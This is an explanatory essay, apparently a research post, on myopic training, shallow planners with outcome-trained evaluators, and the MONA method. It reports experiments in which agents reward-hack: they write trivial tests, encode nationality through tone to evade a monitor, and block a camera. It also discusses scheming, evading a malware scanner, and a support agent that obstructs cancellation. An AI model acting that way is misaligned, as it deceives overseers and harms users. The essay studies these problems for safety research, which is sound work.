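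Ngo also distinguished time in the world from the agent's own time. In debate, a proposed training method, two models exchange arguments and a judge rewards the winner. The debaters plan over many turns, but Ngo counted the method as myopic because their reward does not depend on what happens in the world afterwards. By this standard, a planner that edits files and runs programs is not myopic, but one that searches over lines of a mathematical proof is, even if its evaluator predicts whether the finished proof will be correct.

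### Whether errors in approval spread

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. He instead defended myopic training on the grounds that small errors in a reward function can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small errors in approval probably will not. He cited a boat-racing agent that went round in circles because this earned it reward. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling.

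Suppose, for example, that an agent can begin with a good step worth 0.7 or a weaker one worth 0.6, and that the supervisor overrates the follow-up to the weaker step by 0.2. If the supervisor gives approval and has rated both first steps correctly, the agent begins with the good step, because the later mistake doesn't affect that choice. (With $\gamma=1$, the equivalent reward is $-0.2$ for the weaker first step and 0.8 for its follow-up, which add up to 0.6.) If the same mistake is in an ordinary reward function, the weaker start earns a total of 0.8, more than the good step's 0.7, so the agent learns to take the weaker step to reach the overrated follow-up.

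The calculation assumes that the later mistake doesn't affect the supervisor's rating of the first step. Ngo doubted that this would hold for capable agents. He imagined a model that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and works propaganda into the whole. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest, and the predicted propaganda may sway them. A vaguer prediction might not sway them, but Ngo thought it would also lack the detail needed to supervise difficult work. For example, someone supervising the building of a rocket has to know which nuts and bolts it will need months later.

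Shah replied that a supervisor who saw the berry agent try to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo answered that a supervisor who can notice this can also penalize it through the reward. They disagreed mainly about whether people can judge a step without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they usually do, and pointed out that most people, without forecasting anything, reject killing one patient for organs to save five. He was also counting on an overseer more capable than the agent, built with the help of other models. MONA, a later answer, combines myopic training with far-sighted approval. Filan (2025) discussed it in an interview with the researcher David Lindner.

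Shah's defence does not apply to a scorer that learns from final results. If a loophole in the tests lets some broken programs pass, those attempts get the label 1, and the scorer learns to give a higher score to every earlier step that tends to lead to the loophole. As in the reward case above, the mistake spreads back to earlier steps, and no supervisor has a chance to disapprove of them.

A small search depth does help with errors in the evaluator's own estimates. A planner of depth one may choose an overrated step if the model happens to propose it, but it does not plan a route to overrated steps further ahead. A planner of depth five can plan such a route within its tree. Temporal-difference training can also spread these errors to earlier steps, because it trains early scores on later ones.

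### Feedback given after the attempt

Ngo considered a compromise he called *semi-myopia*, in which the supervisor waits until the attempt is over, looks at what happened, and then rates each action separately. The training is still myopic, because each action is reinforced only by its own rating, but the ratings depend on actual consequences. For example, a supervisor who has read the reply to an agent's email can judge the email much better than one who has seen only the draft.

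However, the agent's actions can influence the rating. If the first ten actions together mislead the supervisor into thinking the result is excellent, the supervisor will approve of all ten. Training then reinforces the whole deception, just as a large reward at the end would have. Ngo therefore thought that semi-myopia reduces the disadvantages of myopic training but leaves more room for manipulation.

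The simplest way to train a leaf evaluator is to label every partial attempt with the final result. This is semi-myopia with an automatic judge. If developers train the policy directly on these labels, the training is no longer myopic. The basic policy-gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the probability of each step in proportion to the final result. With a single reward at the end and $\gamma=1$, this is the same update as rating every step by that result. Semi-myopia differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only if the judge considers more than the outcome, for example by marking a step down for dishonesty even though the attempt succeeded.

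Ngo conceded one difference between myopic and ordinary training. If an agent can interfere with its own feedback at certain moments, ordinary training encourages it to seek out those moments, while myopic training mostly does not. He thought this unimportant because an agent would be very unlikely to discover such interference by accident. That assumption is less safe for coding agents, which may be able to edit their own tests. An outcome-trained evaluator would give high scores to the steps leading up to such an edit if some training attempts had succeeded that way.

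### A short-sighted optimizer with a far-sighted objective

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a different case for myopia. He wanted a model whose objective concerns only its next action, but which can still do everything people might want from advanced AI. Such a model optimizes for properties of its own output rather than for the output's effects on the world.

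Hubinger's main example is a model whose only aim is to produce the output that HCH would produce. HCH ("humans consulting HCH") is an imaginary setup in which a person answers questions by consulting many copies of the same setup, each of which can consult further copies. If HCH drew up a ten-year plan, the model would have to reason about those ten years to match it. It would do this only to get its present answer right, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later result. Hubinger supports this with a proof by Alex Turner that the general incentive to gain power and resources disappears when an objective concerns only an agent's actions and observations.

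Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimistic alignment plans, objected in the comments. He argued that if the model has to design a system of tiny machines that works for days and has consequences far away, the far-sightedness is in the work itself, however short-sighted the parts that do it. A computer's transistors contain no models of the future either. The commenter johnswentworth expected Yudkowsky to say that the far-sightedness had been "wrapped up somewhere else", for instance in HCH, and had made that part dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

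Another commenter, dxu, who was also trying to represent Yudkowsky's view, posed this as a dilemma. A model that faithfully imitates a far-sighted process also imitates any deception that process would engage in, while a model that imitates it too poorly to pick up the deception probably loses the useful planning as well. Hubinger replied that developers should choose a process that would not deceive anyone, and that they would need a model to imitate it only because something like HCH is far too inefficient to run directly. He accepted that HCH is probably not capable enough and suggested other objectives, though he admitted that one of them might lead the model to exploit human approval in unsafe ways.

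Some also doubted that anyone could build such a model. Ngo asked why training a model to imitate HCH would not give it HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that plain training probably would not produce the model he wanted. His plan relies on tools for checking a model's internal workings from early in training, before it can deceive, and he expected these tools to be the hardest part. Joe Collman questioned LCDT, the decision rule Hubinger offered as proof that such agents are possible. Under LCDT, an agent assumes its choices cannot influence other agents. Collman expected this to make such an agent reason badly about any simulation that contains agents, as a simulation of HCH would.

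The shallow planner is a simple case of what the critics describe. It picks the next step with the highest score and ignores the scores of later steps, so its objective concerns only its next action. But the leaf evaluator that assigns those scores was trained on outcomes, so the scores reflect later results. If attempts that misled a reviewer succeeded more often in training, the evaluator will give misleading steps high scores and the planner will take them, even though no part of the system has the goal of deceiving anyone.

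Hubinger's argument survives in a narrower form. He claimed only that a myopic model would have no motive of its own for deception, not that it would behave short-sightedly. An outcome-trained evaluator does not disprove this, but with one, a system can deceive people even without such a motive. Hubinger also required that the imitated process not be deceptive, and for this planner that requirement applies to the outcome labels.

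Carlsmith defends a position between the two sides. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within about a year, legally and ethically, and asks an AI for one next step at a time. The AI's only goal is the immediate reward for its suggestion. If the person can recognize good steps but not invent them, the AI can best earn its reward by suggesting steps that really do lead to the billion. The AI then does superhuman long-term planning without having a long-term goal, and Carlsmith considers this quite a bit safer than an AI whose own goal is to make the billion.

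He lists several reasons for doubt. People may be unable to check the steps that matter most, or developers may fail to give an AI only short-term goals. It may be easy to turn such a system into a dangerous long-term optimizer, and it may not be able to compete with AIs that pursue the long-term goal directly. Replacing the person with an outcome-trained evaluator makes the first problem worse. A person can reject an illegal step that would earn money, but an evaluator trained only on whether the money arrived will rate the step by how much it helps to earn money.

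### Short episodes and long goals

Keeping episodes short may not stop training from encouraging a model to care about later consequences. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the term. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit developers treat as one attempt, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training actively penalizes a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because later events cannot affect the updates.

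The two can differ even when developers have tried to keep episodes separate. In one test, each day counted as an episode, and an agent could take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Taking the point left that day's agent 1 point better off, whatever the previous agent had done. Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that simple agents trained with policy gradients learned to take the point. Some agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward from later episodes.

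This can happen because cooperative days come in runs. Suppose nine out of ten cooperative choices follow a cooperative day, but only half of the selfish ones do. Cooperative choices then earn $0.9\times10=9$ points on average, and selfish ones earn $0.5\times11+0.5\times1=6$. The agent estimates that cooperation is better because it credits each choice with the points left by the day before.

A leaf evaluator could pick up the same pattern if an agent's files persisted between attempts. Attempts that start with useful notes from an earlier attempt will tend to succeed, and the agent may also be more likely to leave notes in those attempts. An evaluator without information about what an attempt started with might then learn to score leaving notes highly, even though it doesn't help the current attempt. Resetting the files between attempts removes the problem, and giving the evaluator a full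 description of the starting point should reduce it.

Selection between training runs can also create incentives that span episodes. Carlsmith describes a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft. Developers then keep the agent that did best in the last game, so an agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. He expects this kind of selection to be weaker than ordinary training in many cases.

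Predictions make the boundary harder to draw. A supervisor might rate an action on Monday by predicting what it will have caused by Friday. If the predictions were perfect, the model would receive the same updates as if the supervisor had waited until Friday. Carlsmith nevertheless defines the incentivized episode by events that have already happened, so here it ends on Monday. He warns that training on such predictions can produce long-horizon optimizers even when the incentivized episode is short. The same applies when developers train a policy on the scores of an outcome-trained evaluator, because each score arrives immediately and predicts how the attempt will end.

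Training on predicted results may also be riskier than training on observed ones. Carlsmith (2023), in *Is scheming more likely in models trained to have long-term goals?*, gives the example of a supervisor who can tell that a model's work will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. Feedback based on the actual results could take that harm into account. A supervisor who can't foresee it is more likely to instill a harmful long-term goal by accident.

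If developers use the evaluator only to choose steps during search, its forecasts never change the language model's weights and cannot give the model a new goal. Carlsmith makes the related point that agents assembled from trained components can pursue long-term goals set by their users without being trained on whether they achieve them. He does not count these agents as schemers, although they can behave like schemers in some ways. If developers also train the model on the planner's choices, as in the AlphaZero loop, the forecasts do shape the model, and Carlsmith's concerns about long-term goals apply.

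### Whether AlphaZero optimizes reward

Alignment researchers disagree about whether AlphaZero itself optimizes reward. One side says it clearly does, because with enough time its search would cover the whole game tree and find the true result of every line of play, despite any errors in the network's evaluations. On this view, the network only reduces the amount of search needed. Supporters also point out that programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when ahead, because a safe win by a small margin earns as much reward as a big one.

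The other side replies that the search rarely reaches the end of the game. It scores almost every leaf with a learned evaluation, so the program pursues whatever that evaluation rates highly. The evaluation was trained on rewards, but it may have learned to favor something that merely correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces. These researchers accept that a system optimizes reward if most of its strength comes from searching on the reward itself.

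The second description fits a shallow language-model planner better. In a twenty-step episode, a depth-one planner reaches no final result until the last step, so its search can do little to correct the evaluator. Correcting it requires retraining on new results. The planner therefore optimizes predicted success.

Under either description, the planner can make far-sighted choices even if the language model has no lasting goal. Suppose developers replaced the critic in the bug-fixing planner with one that predicts whether the finished repair will change fewer than ten lines. The planner would now work towards small repairs, even though the language model's weights hadn't changed. Testing the language model alone might not reveal the old aim or the new one.

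Developers can remove the planner's aim by disconnecting the critic, which is easier than removing a goal the model has learned. This does not make the planner's actions safer while the critic is connected. The language model may also have its own goals from earlier training, which could influence the steps it proposes.

### What each safety property depends on

Four properties that people hope to get from short-sighted AI depend on different parts of such a planner.

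| Safety property | Search depth | Leaf labels | The language model's own cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive to trade present score for future score | Does not provide it if the leaf scores forecast success | Settle it for the planner's choices within an episode | Settles it for the model |
| No coordination with later selves | No effect | Matter if one episode can affect the next | The model may cooperate with its copies anyway |
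| No interest beyond the episode | No effect | Can avoid encouraging such an interest but cannot rule it out | Settles it |
| Plans a human can follow | Helps by keeping the tree small | Determine what a high score means | Can give a step a purpose that nobody sees |

With an outcome-trained evaluator, the planner routinely accepts a lower score now for a higher one later, as when it chooses to reproduce a crash before repairing anything. If the evaluator's training labels cover only the current step, the planner no longer chooses actions for this reason, though the model may still propose them for it.

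A small search depth offers some protection against schemes that the base policy would seldom complete. Suppose an agent can write either honest tests or trivially easy ones. After writing honest tests, the base policy passes 60% of the time. After writing easy tests, it exploits them one time in ten and then always passes. Otherwise it passes half the time, because the tests no longer help it find mistakes. Easy tests are therefore worth $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$, which is less than 0.6, so a planner of depth one writes honest tests. A planner of depth two would find the exploit if the model proposed it. Retraining the evaluator on the planner's own choices could also remove the protection, because easy tests would be worth 1 if the planner always took the exploit.

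The relevant test for coordination with later selves is the button that increases reward now but reduces it by more in the next episode. A planner of any search depth might press it. Developers can keep the labels from rewarding coordination by preventing episodes from affecting each other, and by checking whether the training method gives credit across episodes, as Q-learning did. A model might still cooperate with its copies if it reasons that they will decide as it does, although training would tend to discourage this whenever it lowered the current reward.

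Outcome labels that stop at the end of an episode do not directly train a model to care about anything later. Carlsmith notes that even month-long episodes cannot directly teach a model to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. But he suspects that episodes this long make longer-term goals more likely, since a model that often reasons about the future has more of the habits that scheming requires.

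Only evidence about the model can settle whether it has such goals, and measuring a planner's search depth does not provide that evidence. In a later essay, Carlsmith contrasts two kinds of experiment. Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal, often in strong terms, and tested whether they were *able* to scheme for it. Greenblatt and colleagues relied mainly on a model's default motivations, which Carlsmith regards as more direct evidence of whether models are *inclined* to scheme.

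Shallow search keeps the advantage of being easier to follow, since a person can read four proposed steps and their scores far more easily than a tree with thousands of leaves. But a reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.60 why a step such as reproducing a crash should help, or whether the expected success comes from a good repair or from a loophole in the tests. If the scorer was trained on labels for valid steps, the reviewer can check a high score by examining the step itself. A scorer trained on outcomes is harder to check because the reviewer has to work out what it predicts will happen next, for example by sampling a few rollouts from the step.

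## Building a planner whose foresight comes from an overseer

A leaf evaluator can learn from an overseer instead of from final results. The overseer predicts how useful each step will be before anyone knows how the attempt ends. The planner still prefers steps with good long-term prospects, but a step gets credit only for benefits the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues presented a training method based on this idea, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. MONA trains a policy that runs without search, but its objective closely resembles that of a depth-limited planner. One of the paper's experiments tested what happens when the approval comes from results instead of an overseer's forecast.

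### One reward and one forecast

In a post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which reinforcement learning can teach an agent to take account of the future. In *foresight via optimization*, training gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. In *foresight via reward*, the person who sets the reward raises it for actions that look useful for later. MONA uses only foresight via reward. At position $s$, the policy should choose the action that attains

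$$\max_a\left[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the attempt. Later rewards do not appear in the formula. In bug fixing, approval would decide nearly every step, and an overseer could approve of reproducing the crash because programmers know that this helps.

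To train a language model this way, developers record whole attempts, split them into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary reinforcement-learning update on each step separately. If the tests pass at step ten, the reward for passing makes step ten more likely but does not affect step one.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA limits which events the agent has an incentive to control. They draw a graph with an arrow from each event to the events it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* on an event if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that event, to something that training maximizes for that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later position and reward lies on such a path. Under MONA, training maximizes only an action's own reward and approval, so the agent has control incentives on those two and on the action's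 immediate result, but on nothing later.

The agent does have an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a useless step look promising. The theorem also depends on the graph having no arrow from later events back to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the attempt turns out before giving approval, that arrow exists, and the agent regains an incentive to influence later events.

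### Adding search before the approval

MONA also has a version in which training counts the rewards of several steps before the approval takes over:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)+r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right].$$

This is called *M-step myopia*. It has the same form as the depth-limited planner's objective, with a few actual rewards followed by a score for everything beyond them, except that approval replaces the learned value $\hat V$. The optimization horizon is set by $M$, and the evaluation horizon by how far ahead the overseer looks. (The formula counts one more reward than $M$, but in the experiments $M=1$ means plain MONA.)

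Unlike a discount factor, $M$ is a sharp cutoff, so rewards beyond it have no direct influence on a choice, though they can influence it indirectly. With a horizon of three steps, the choice at step 1 depends on how the policy will behave at step 3, and rewards from step 5 have shaped that behavior during training. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than optimizing over the whole episode, but they say its effects are hard to predict. A planner that searches three steps ahead avoids this indirect influence during the search because it optimizes all three steps over the same horizon.

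A longer horizon usually earns more reward, but the paper has a counterexample. Filan's interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, illustrates it with two paths. The first gives rewards of $+1$, $-10$ and $+100$, and the second gives $-1$, $+10$ and $-100$. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends up with $91$. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares $-9$ with $+9$, takes the second path and ends up with $-91$. Such cases are one reason Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon always rules out longer hacks.

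The guarantees for exact leaf scores provably carry over to approval. If approval is given by an expert's value function, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can outperform imitation. If approval is given by the optimal value function, the trained policy is optimal, but it also learns any hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning would, as Ngo argued about perfect approval.

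### The two language-model experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, older model, and in one grid world. In each language-model task, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same step rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the coding task, the earlier example of multi-step reward hacking, the agent wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for correctness. After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over training, the MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate tests it never saw.

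MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests, but it encourages thorough ones only if they are rated higher. Lindner told Filan that the rating model probably rated thorough tests somewhat higher, although its instructions covered only correctness. He considers this realistic, since a human reviewer would find ten identical tests odd. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

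The second task, Loan Applications, required the agent to approve or reject invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. By design, every Welsh applicant in the data was recorded as accepted and every English applicant as rejected. Accepting only applicants whose income exceeded their expenses would match the recorded decision just 70% of the time. The agent first summarized the application, and a monitoring model penalized any hint of nationality. The agent then decided from the summary alone, earning $+1$ for matching the recorded decision and $-1$ otherwise.

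Without nationality, the best possible average reward is $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The MONA agent reached about this level. The ordinary agent exceeded it, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For one applicant with almost no money left after expenses, it wrote a favorable summary of the Welsh version and a wary one of the otherwise identical English version.

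Subtracting a penalty for suspicious steps may not make an outcome-trained evaluator safe. The ordinary agent had such a penalty, and it learned a strategy that earned the outcome reward without triggering the monitor. The penalty may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded mentioning nationality, and the agent still used tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

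### When rollouts supply the approval

The experiment most relevant to shallow planners changed only the source of the approval in Loan Applications. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen policy (one no longer being trained) made the loan decision, and the result became the approval for the summary. Training still reinforced each step only by its own score, with no reward passed back from the agent's own later decision.

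Multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen policy responded to the tone without any training to decode it. Once again, changing the nationality changed the decisions. This did not happen when approval came from a language model that rated the summary itself.

An invented example shows how one-step training can produce this. Suppose an English and a Welsh applicant have the same finances, with a small monthly surplus. The frozen policy accepts 80% of the time after a neutral summary and 30% of the time after a gloomy one. The table gives the average approval for each summary.

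| Applicant | Recorded decision | Neutral summary | Gloomy summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Reject | $-0.6$ | $+0.4$ |
| Welsh | Accept | $+0.6$ | $-0.4$ |

Training on these scores teaches the agent to write gloomily about the English applicant and neutrally about the Welsh one. The agent never has to look beyond the summary, because the rollout has already turned the later decision into an immediate score. A rater who checks only for mentions of nationality would give all four summaries the same score, so training on those scores would not teach the agent to vary its tone.

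Monte Carlo leaf labels, such as those in Math-Shepherd, come from nearly the same procedure.

| Stage | Approval in the loan experiment | Monte Carlo leaf label |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The agent's summary | A partial attempt |
| Continuation | A frozen policy makes the decision | A completer finishes the attempt, usually several times |
| Check | Whether the decision matches the record | Whether the final answer is correct |
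| Result | A reward for writing that summary | A training label for the leaf evaluator |
| Use | Changes the policy during training | Lets the evaluator rank candidate steps during search |

Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd among the methods that cannot supply approval for MONA, because its labels depend on observed consequences.

The first three stages are essentially the same, so a leaf evaluator trained on rollouts in the loan task should also learn to prefer the gloomy summary for the English applicant. A planner would presumably then act on this preference, but the experiment didn't test that. MONA trains a policy, and nobody used rollout scores to choose among drafts at run time.

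For the hack to appear during search, the evaluator would need access to the original application so that it could tell which applicants the gloomy tone suits. The language model would also have to draft a gloomy summary. A planner with four drafts can only pick the gloomiest one, whereas training can make a rare tone common over thousands of updates. The effect would therefore probably start out weaker in search, though it could grow if developers trained the model on the planner's choices.

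The frozen policy also limits which hacks get credit. An appendix to the paper compares the agent's decisions with those of a frozen model given the same summaries. Early in ordinary training, the summaries worked almost as well on the frozen model, so they relied on reactions to tone that the model already had. Later the agent learned a private code that it could read better than the frozen model could. Farquhar and colleagues say the early strategy is closer to a single-step hack, but they call a very similar strategy in the rollout experiment multi-step. Whichever label is right, a score based on a frozen completer would reward the early strategy and give less credit to the private code. Retraining the completer along with the planner would remove this limit.

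### When a short horizon prevents the hack

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, shows that a short horizon can still matter. An agent on a small grid, usually four by four, earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent can first block the camera with a box, then push both boxes into the hole and earn two points. Each move subtracts 0.01 points, so the second box adds more than the extra moves take away.

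The approval came from a policy that behaves as intended and pushes in only one box. The approval for each action was the reward that this policy could expect to earn afterwards. Blocking the camera received no extra approval, because this policy would never push in the second box and so had no use for a blocked camera.

With a horizon of one step, the agent learned the intended behavior. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where doing so quickly led to the extra point. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera from every starting position. The horizon at which this hack appears depends on the number of moves between blocking the camera and collecting the extra point. In a variant of the grid where blocking the camera takes two or three boxes, the agent could safely use a longer horizon.

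This experiment carries over to search more directly than the loan experiment does. In its main version, the agent was a table of exact values, updated $M$ times before the agent chose its move, so it made the same choices as an exhaustive search $M$ steps deep over the same rewards and approvals. The approval did not reward the hack here, so depth was the cause.

Both scores are forecasts under a fixed policy, but the two experiments have different results because the policies act differently after the search ends. The frozen loan policy completes the hack unintentionally, because negative summaries make it reject applicants. The intended policy in Camera Dropbox would never complete the hack, so the agent has to find the whole sequence through its own optimization. As in the earlier calculation with easy tests, a small search depth protects only against schemes that the policy behind the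 leaf score would rarely complete.

The researchers also tested poor approval by adding random errors. A one-step agent with very noisy approval failed at the task, but a longer horizon could compensate. Lindner recalled that horizons of roughly five to fifteen steps still gave good behavior without the hack. This range shrank as the noise grew, because the agent needed a longer horizon to overcome the errors, while the horizon it needed to find the hack stayed the same. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

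Random errors are a mild test, because a real overseer repeats the same kinds of mistake and an agent can learn to exploit them. Lindner expects most such biases to lower performance without rewarding the agent for preparing a hack, but considers the question open.

### Six ways to construct the approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval and rank them roughly from safest to least safe. Each could also supply the scores or training labels for a leaf evaluator. The table adapts their list to a planner.

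| How the overseer scores a leaf | Safety given up | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the attempt themselves | The least, though the step can still mislead them | Plans they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Somewhat more room for steps that only look useful | Plans whose benefits they cannot see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee the reward without reporting the hack behind it | Plans the forecaster cannot foresee |
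| Finishes the attempt in a simulator or in reality and uses the result | Hacks they might complete without noticing | Plans only the agent could finish |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Nearly all, except for hacks the simulator cannot reproduce | Plans that depend on details missing from the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the reward | All of MONA's protection | None compared with ordinary training |

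The main language-model experiments used the second method. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognize a good plan they could not have devised. In the bug-fixing example, a programmer would read each proposed step and estimate how much it should help the model, without running the rest of the attempt.

Monte Carlo labels from a fixed completer are closest to the fourth method, except that a language model finishes the attempt instead of the overseer. Labels copied from the agent's own attempts are closest to the sixth. Most outcome-trained evaluators therefore fall in the bottom half of the table. Their developers want accurate forecasts of success, and observed results are the most direct source for these.

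The third method shows that a better forecaster is not always safer. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market could notice the code in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, but they would have no reason to tell the overseer that the reward came from nationality. The overseer would then approve of the summary because of the market price.

In the interview, Filan said the general danger arises when the approver foresees a high reward but not how the agent will get it. An approver who doesn't foresee the reward gives the preparation for a hack no special credit, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack can refuse to approve. In Filan's example, an agent sets up a company or a program with a sensible-looking goal, and the approver can see that the company or program will pursue the goal but not that it will use harmful means. Lindner thought that a human imagining the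 future unaided would seldom be in this position, but agreed that a prediction market could be.

An outcome-trained leaf evaluator is in this position by design, since its labels record success but not how the agent achieved it.

Developers can give the overseer more information without using the final outcome. The agent can explain each step before the overseer rates it, although this also gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer. In a comment on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action when an agent uses a computer. He considers this safe, and it should prevent simple mistakes such as approving a click on the wrong link. This is easy during training, but during search the planner would have to run each candidate action before choosing one, which is possible only if it can undo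 the ones it rejects.

### Replacing the overseer with a learned model

A planner may score thousands of leaves per task, far more than a person could rate, so developers would have to train an evaluator on a sample of the overseer's ratings to predict the rest. Another commenter on the post suggests having people compare two next steps and judge both progress and clarity. A leap that the rater cannot follow would rank below several smaller steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap was correct. For long attempts, two models could debate the merits of each step to help the rater. An evaluator trained on these judgments would predict what an informed person would approve of, and its labels would not include final results.

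*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt at learned approval, though with a simpler kind of evaluator. Heath repackaged the published code, compared ordinary training with MONA under ideal approval, and then replaced that approval with small trained classifiers.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
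| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows provide only limited confirmation of the original contrast, because Heath took the figures from result files released by the original team, without retraining the agents. The last row comes from new training, mostly with one random seed per setting.

The absence of hacking in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because in nearly nine out of ten attempts the agent did neither the intended task nor the hack. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might bring back the skill, the hack, or both.

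The learned approval also relied on information that a real overseer may lack. Its score was the predicted probability of intended behavior minus the predicted probability of the hack, so training it required examples labeled as hacks. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work even when nobody can recognize the hack. A more faithful test would train the evaluator on forecasts by people who had never seen the camera trick, and then train the agent for as long as the original team did.

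### What an overseer's foresight leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In some runs of the coding task, the agent wrote good tests and then a program that recognized each test input and printed the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect than multi-step ones because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less opportunity to reach unfamiliar situations.

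This argument depends on what developers count as a step. An overseer can closely check a step that is a single command, but if a step is an hour of independent work, the agent can write easy tests and exploit them before anyone rates its work. A planner that looks one long step ahead may therefore allow longer schemes than one that looks five smaller steps ahead. Lindner suggests making steps as long as possible without letting the model cause catastrophic harm, or set up a plan that can't be recovered from, within a single step. Nobody knows how short steps would have to be for very capable systems.

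Approval also gives the agent a reason to impress the approver. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of chatbots that agree with users to earn higher ratings, a single-step hack that MONA cannot fix. A planner with an approval-trained evaluator would have a similar problem, and comparing more candidates would make it worse.

MONA does not guarantee that multi-step hacks never occur. A series of steps that each look best to the overseer might happen to lead to one. A model might also have acquired its own goals and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA's training does not reward this behavior, but does not necessarily remove it.

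It is hard to estimate how much performance MONA loses. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and turned out to be excellent. They think such a move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human overseers would not have foreseen its benefits. Filan was less sure, noting that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and that people can often understand a computer's unusual opening moves after playing about ten moves forward. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

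Filan's point suggests combining approval with some search. The planner could search ten moves ahead and ask the overseer to judge the resulting position, which may be easier to assess than the first move alone. It would find more good moves that the overseer would have missed, but also more hacks that take ten moves or fewer.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* places MONA among methods that limit how strongly an agent optimizes. Another is the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the top one. A planner could do this with its leaf scores, for example by choosing at random among the top four of 20 candidates. It would be less likely to choose the most overrated step, but with outcome-trained scores, the top four could all contribute to the same hack. Lindner doesn't think theory clearly favors either quantilizers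 or MONA and would like experiments comparing them.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring first and did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They expected the case for MONA to grow stronger as agents became able to hide what they were doing. They describe an agent trained to make money that starts emailing malicious software. If developers penalize it whenever a scanner finds the code, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code to evade the scanner. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval unless the overseer saw some benefit.

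## Judging agents whose success signals reach far into the future

A company that sells subscriptions might judge its support agent by whether customers still subscribe 90 days after a conversation. Since an episode runs until the final result, a ten-minute conversation then becomes part of a 90-day episode. A leaf evaluator trained to predict that result forecasts 90 days ahead, even if the planner around it examines only one reply at a time.

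### One ticket, two labels

Suppose a customer writes that the app keeps losing files and they want to cancel. The language model drafts three possible next steps: refund the last payment, send a partial fix that prevents most of the losses, or make cancellation hard by sending the customer through a series of forms. The planner looks one step ahead and picks the step with the highest score. The table gives invented probabilities, and we assume the scorer predicts them exactly.

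| Success label | Refund | Partial fix | Making cancellation hard | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket closes today | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Refund |
| Customer still subscribes after 90 days | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Making cancellation hard |

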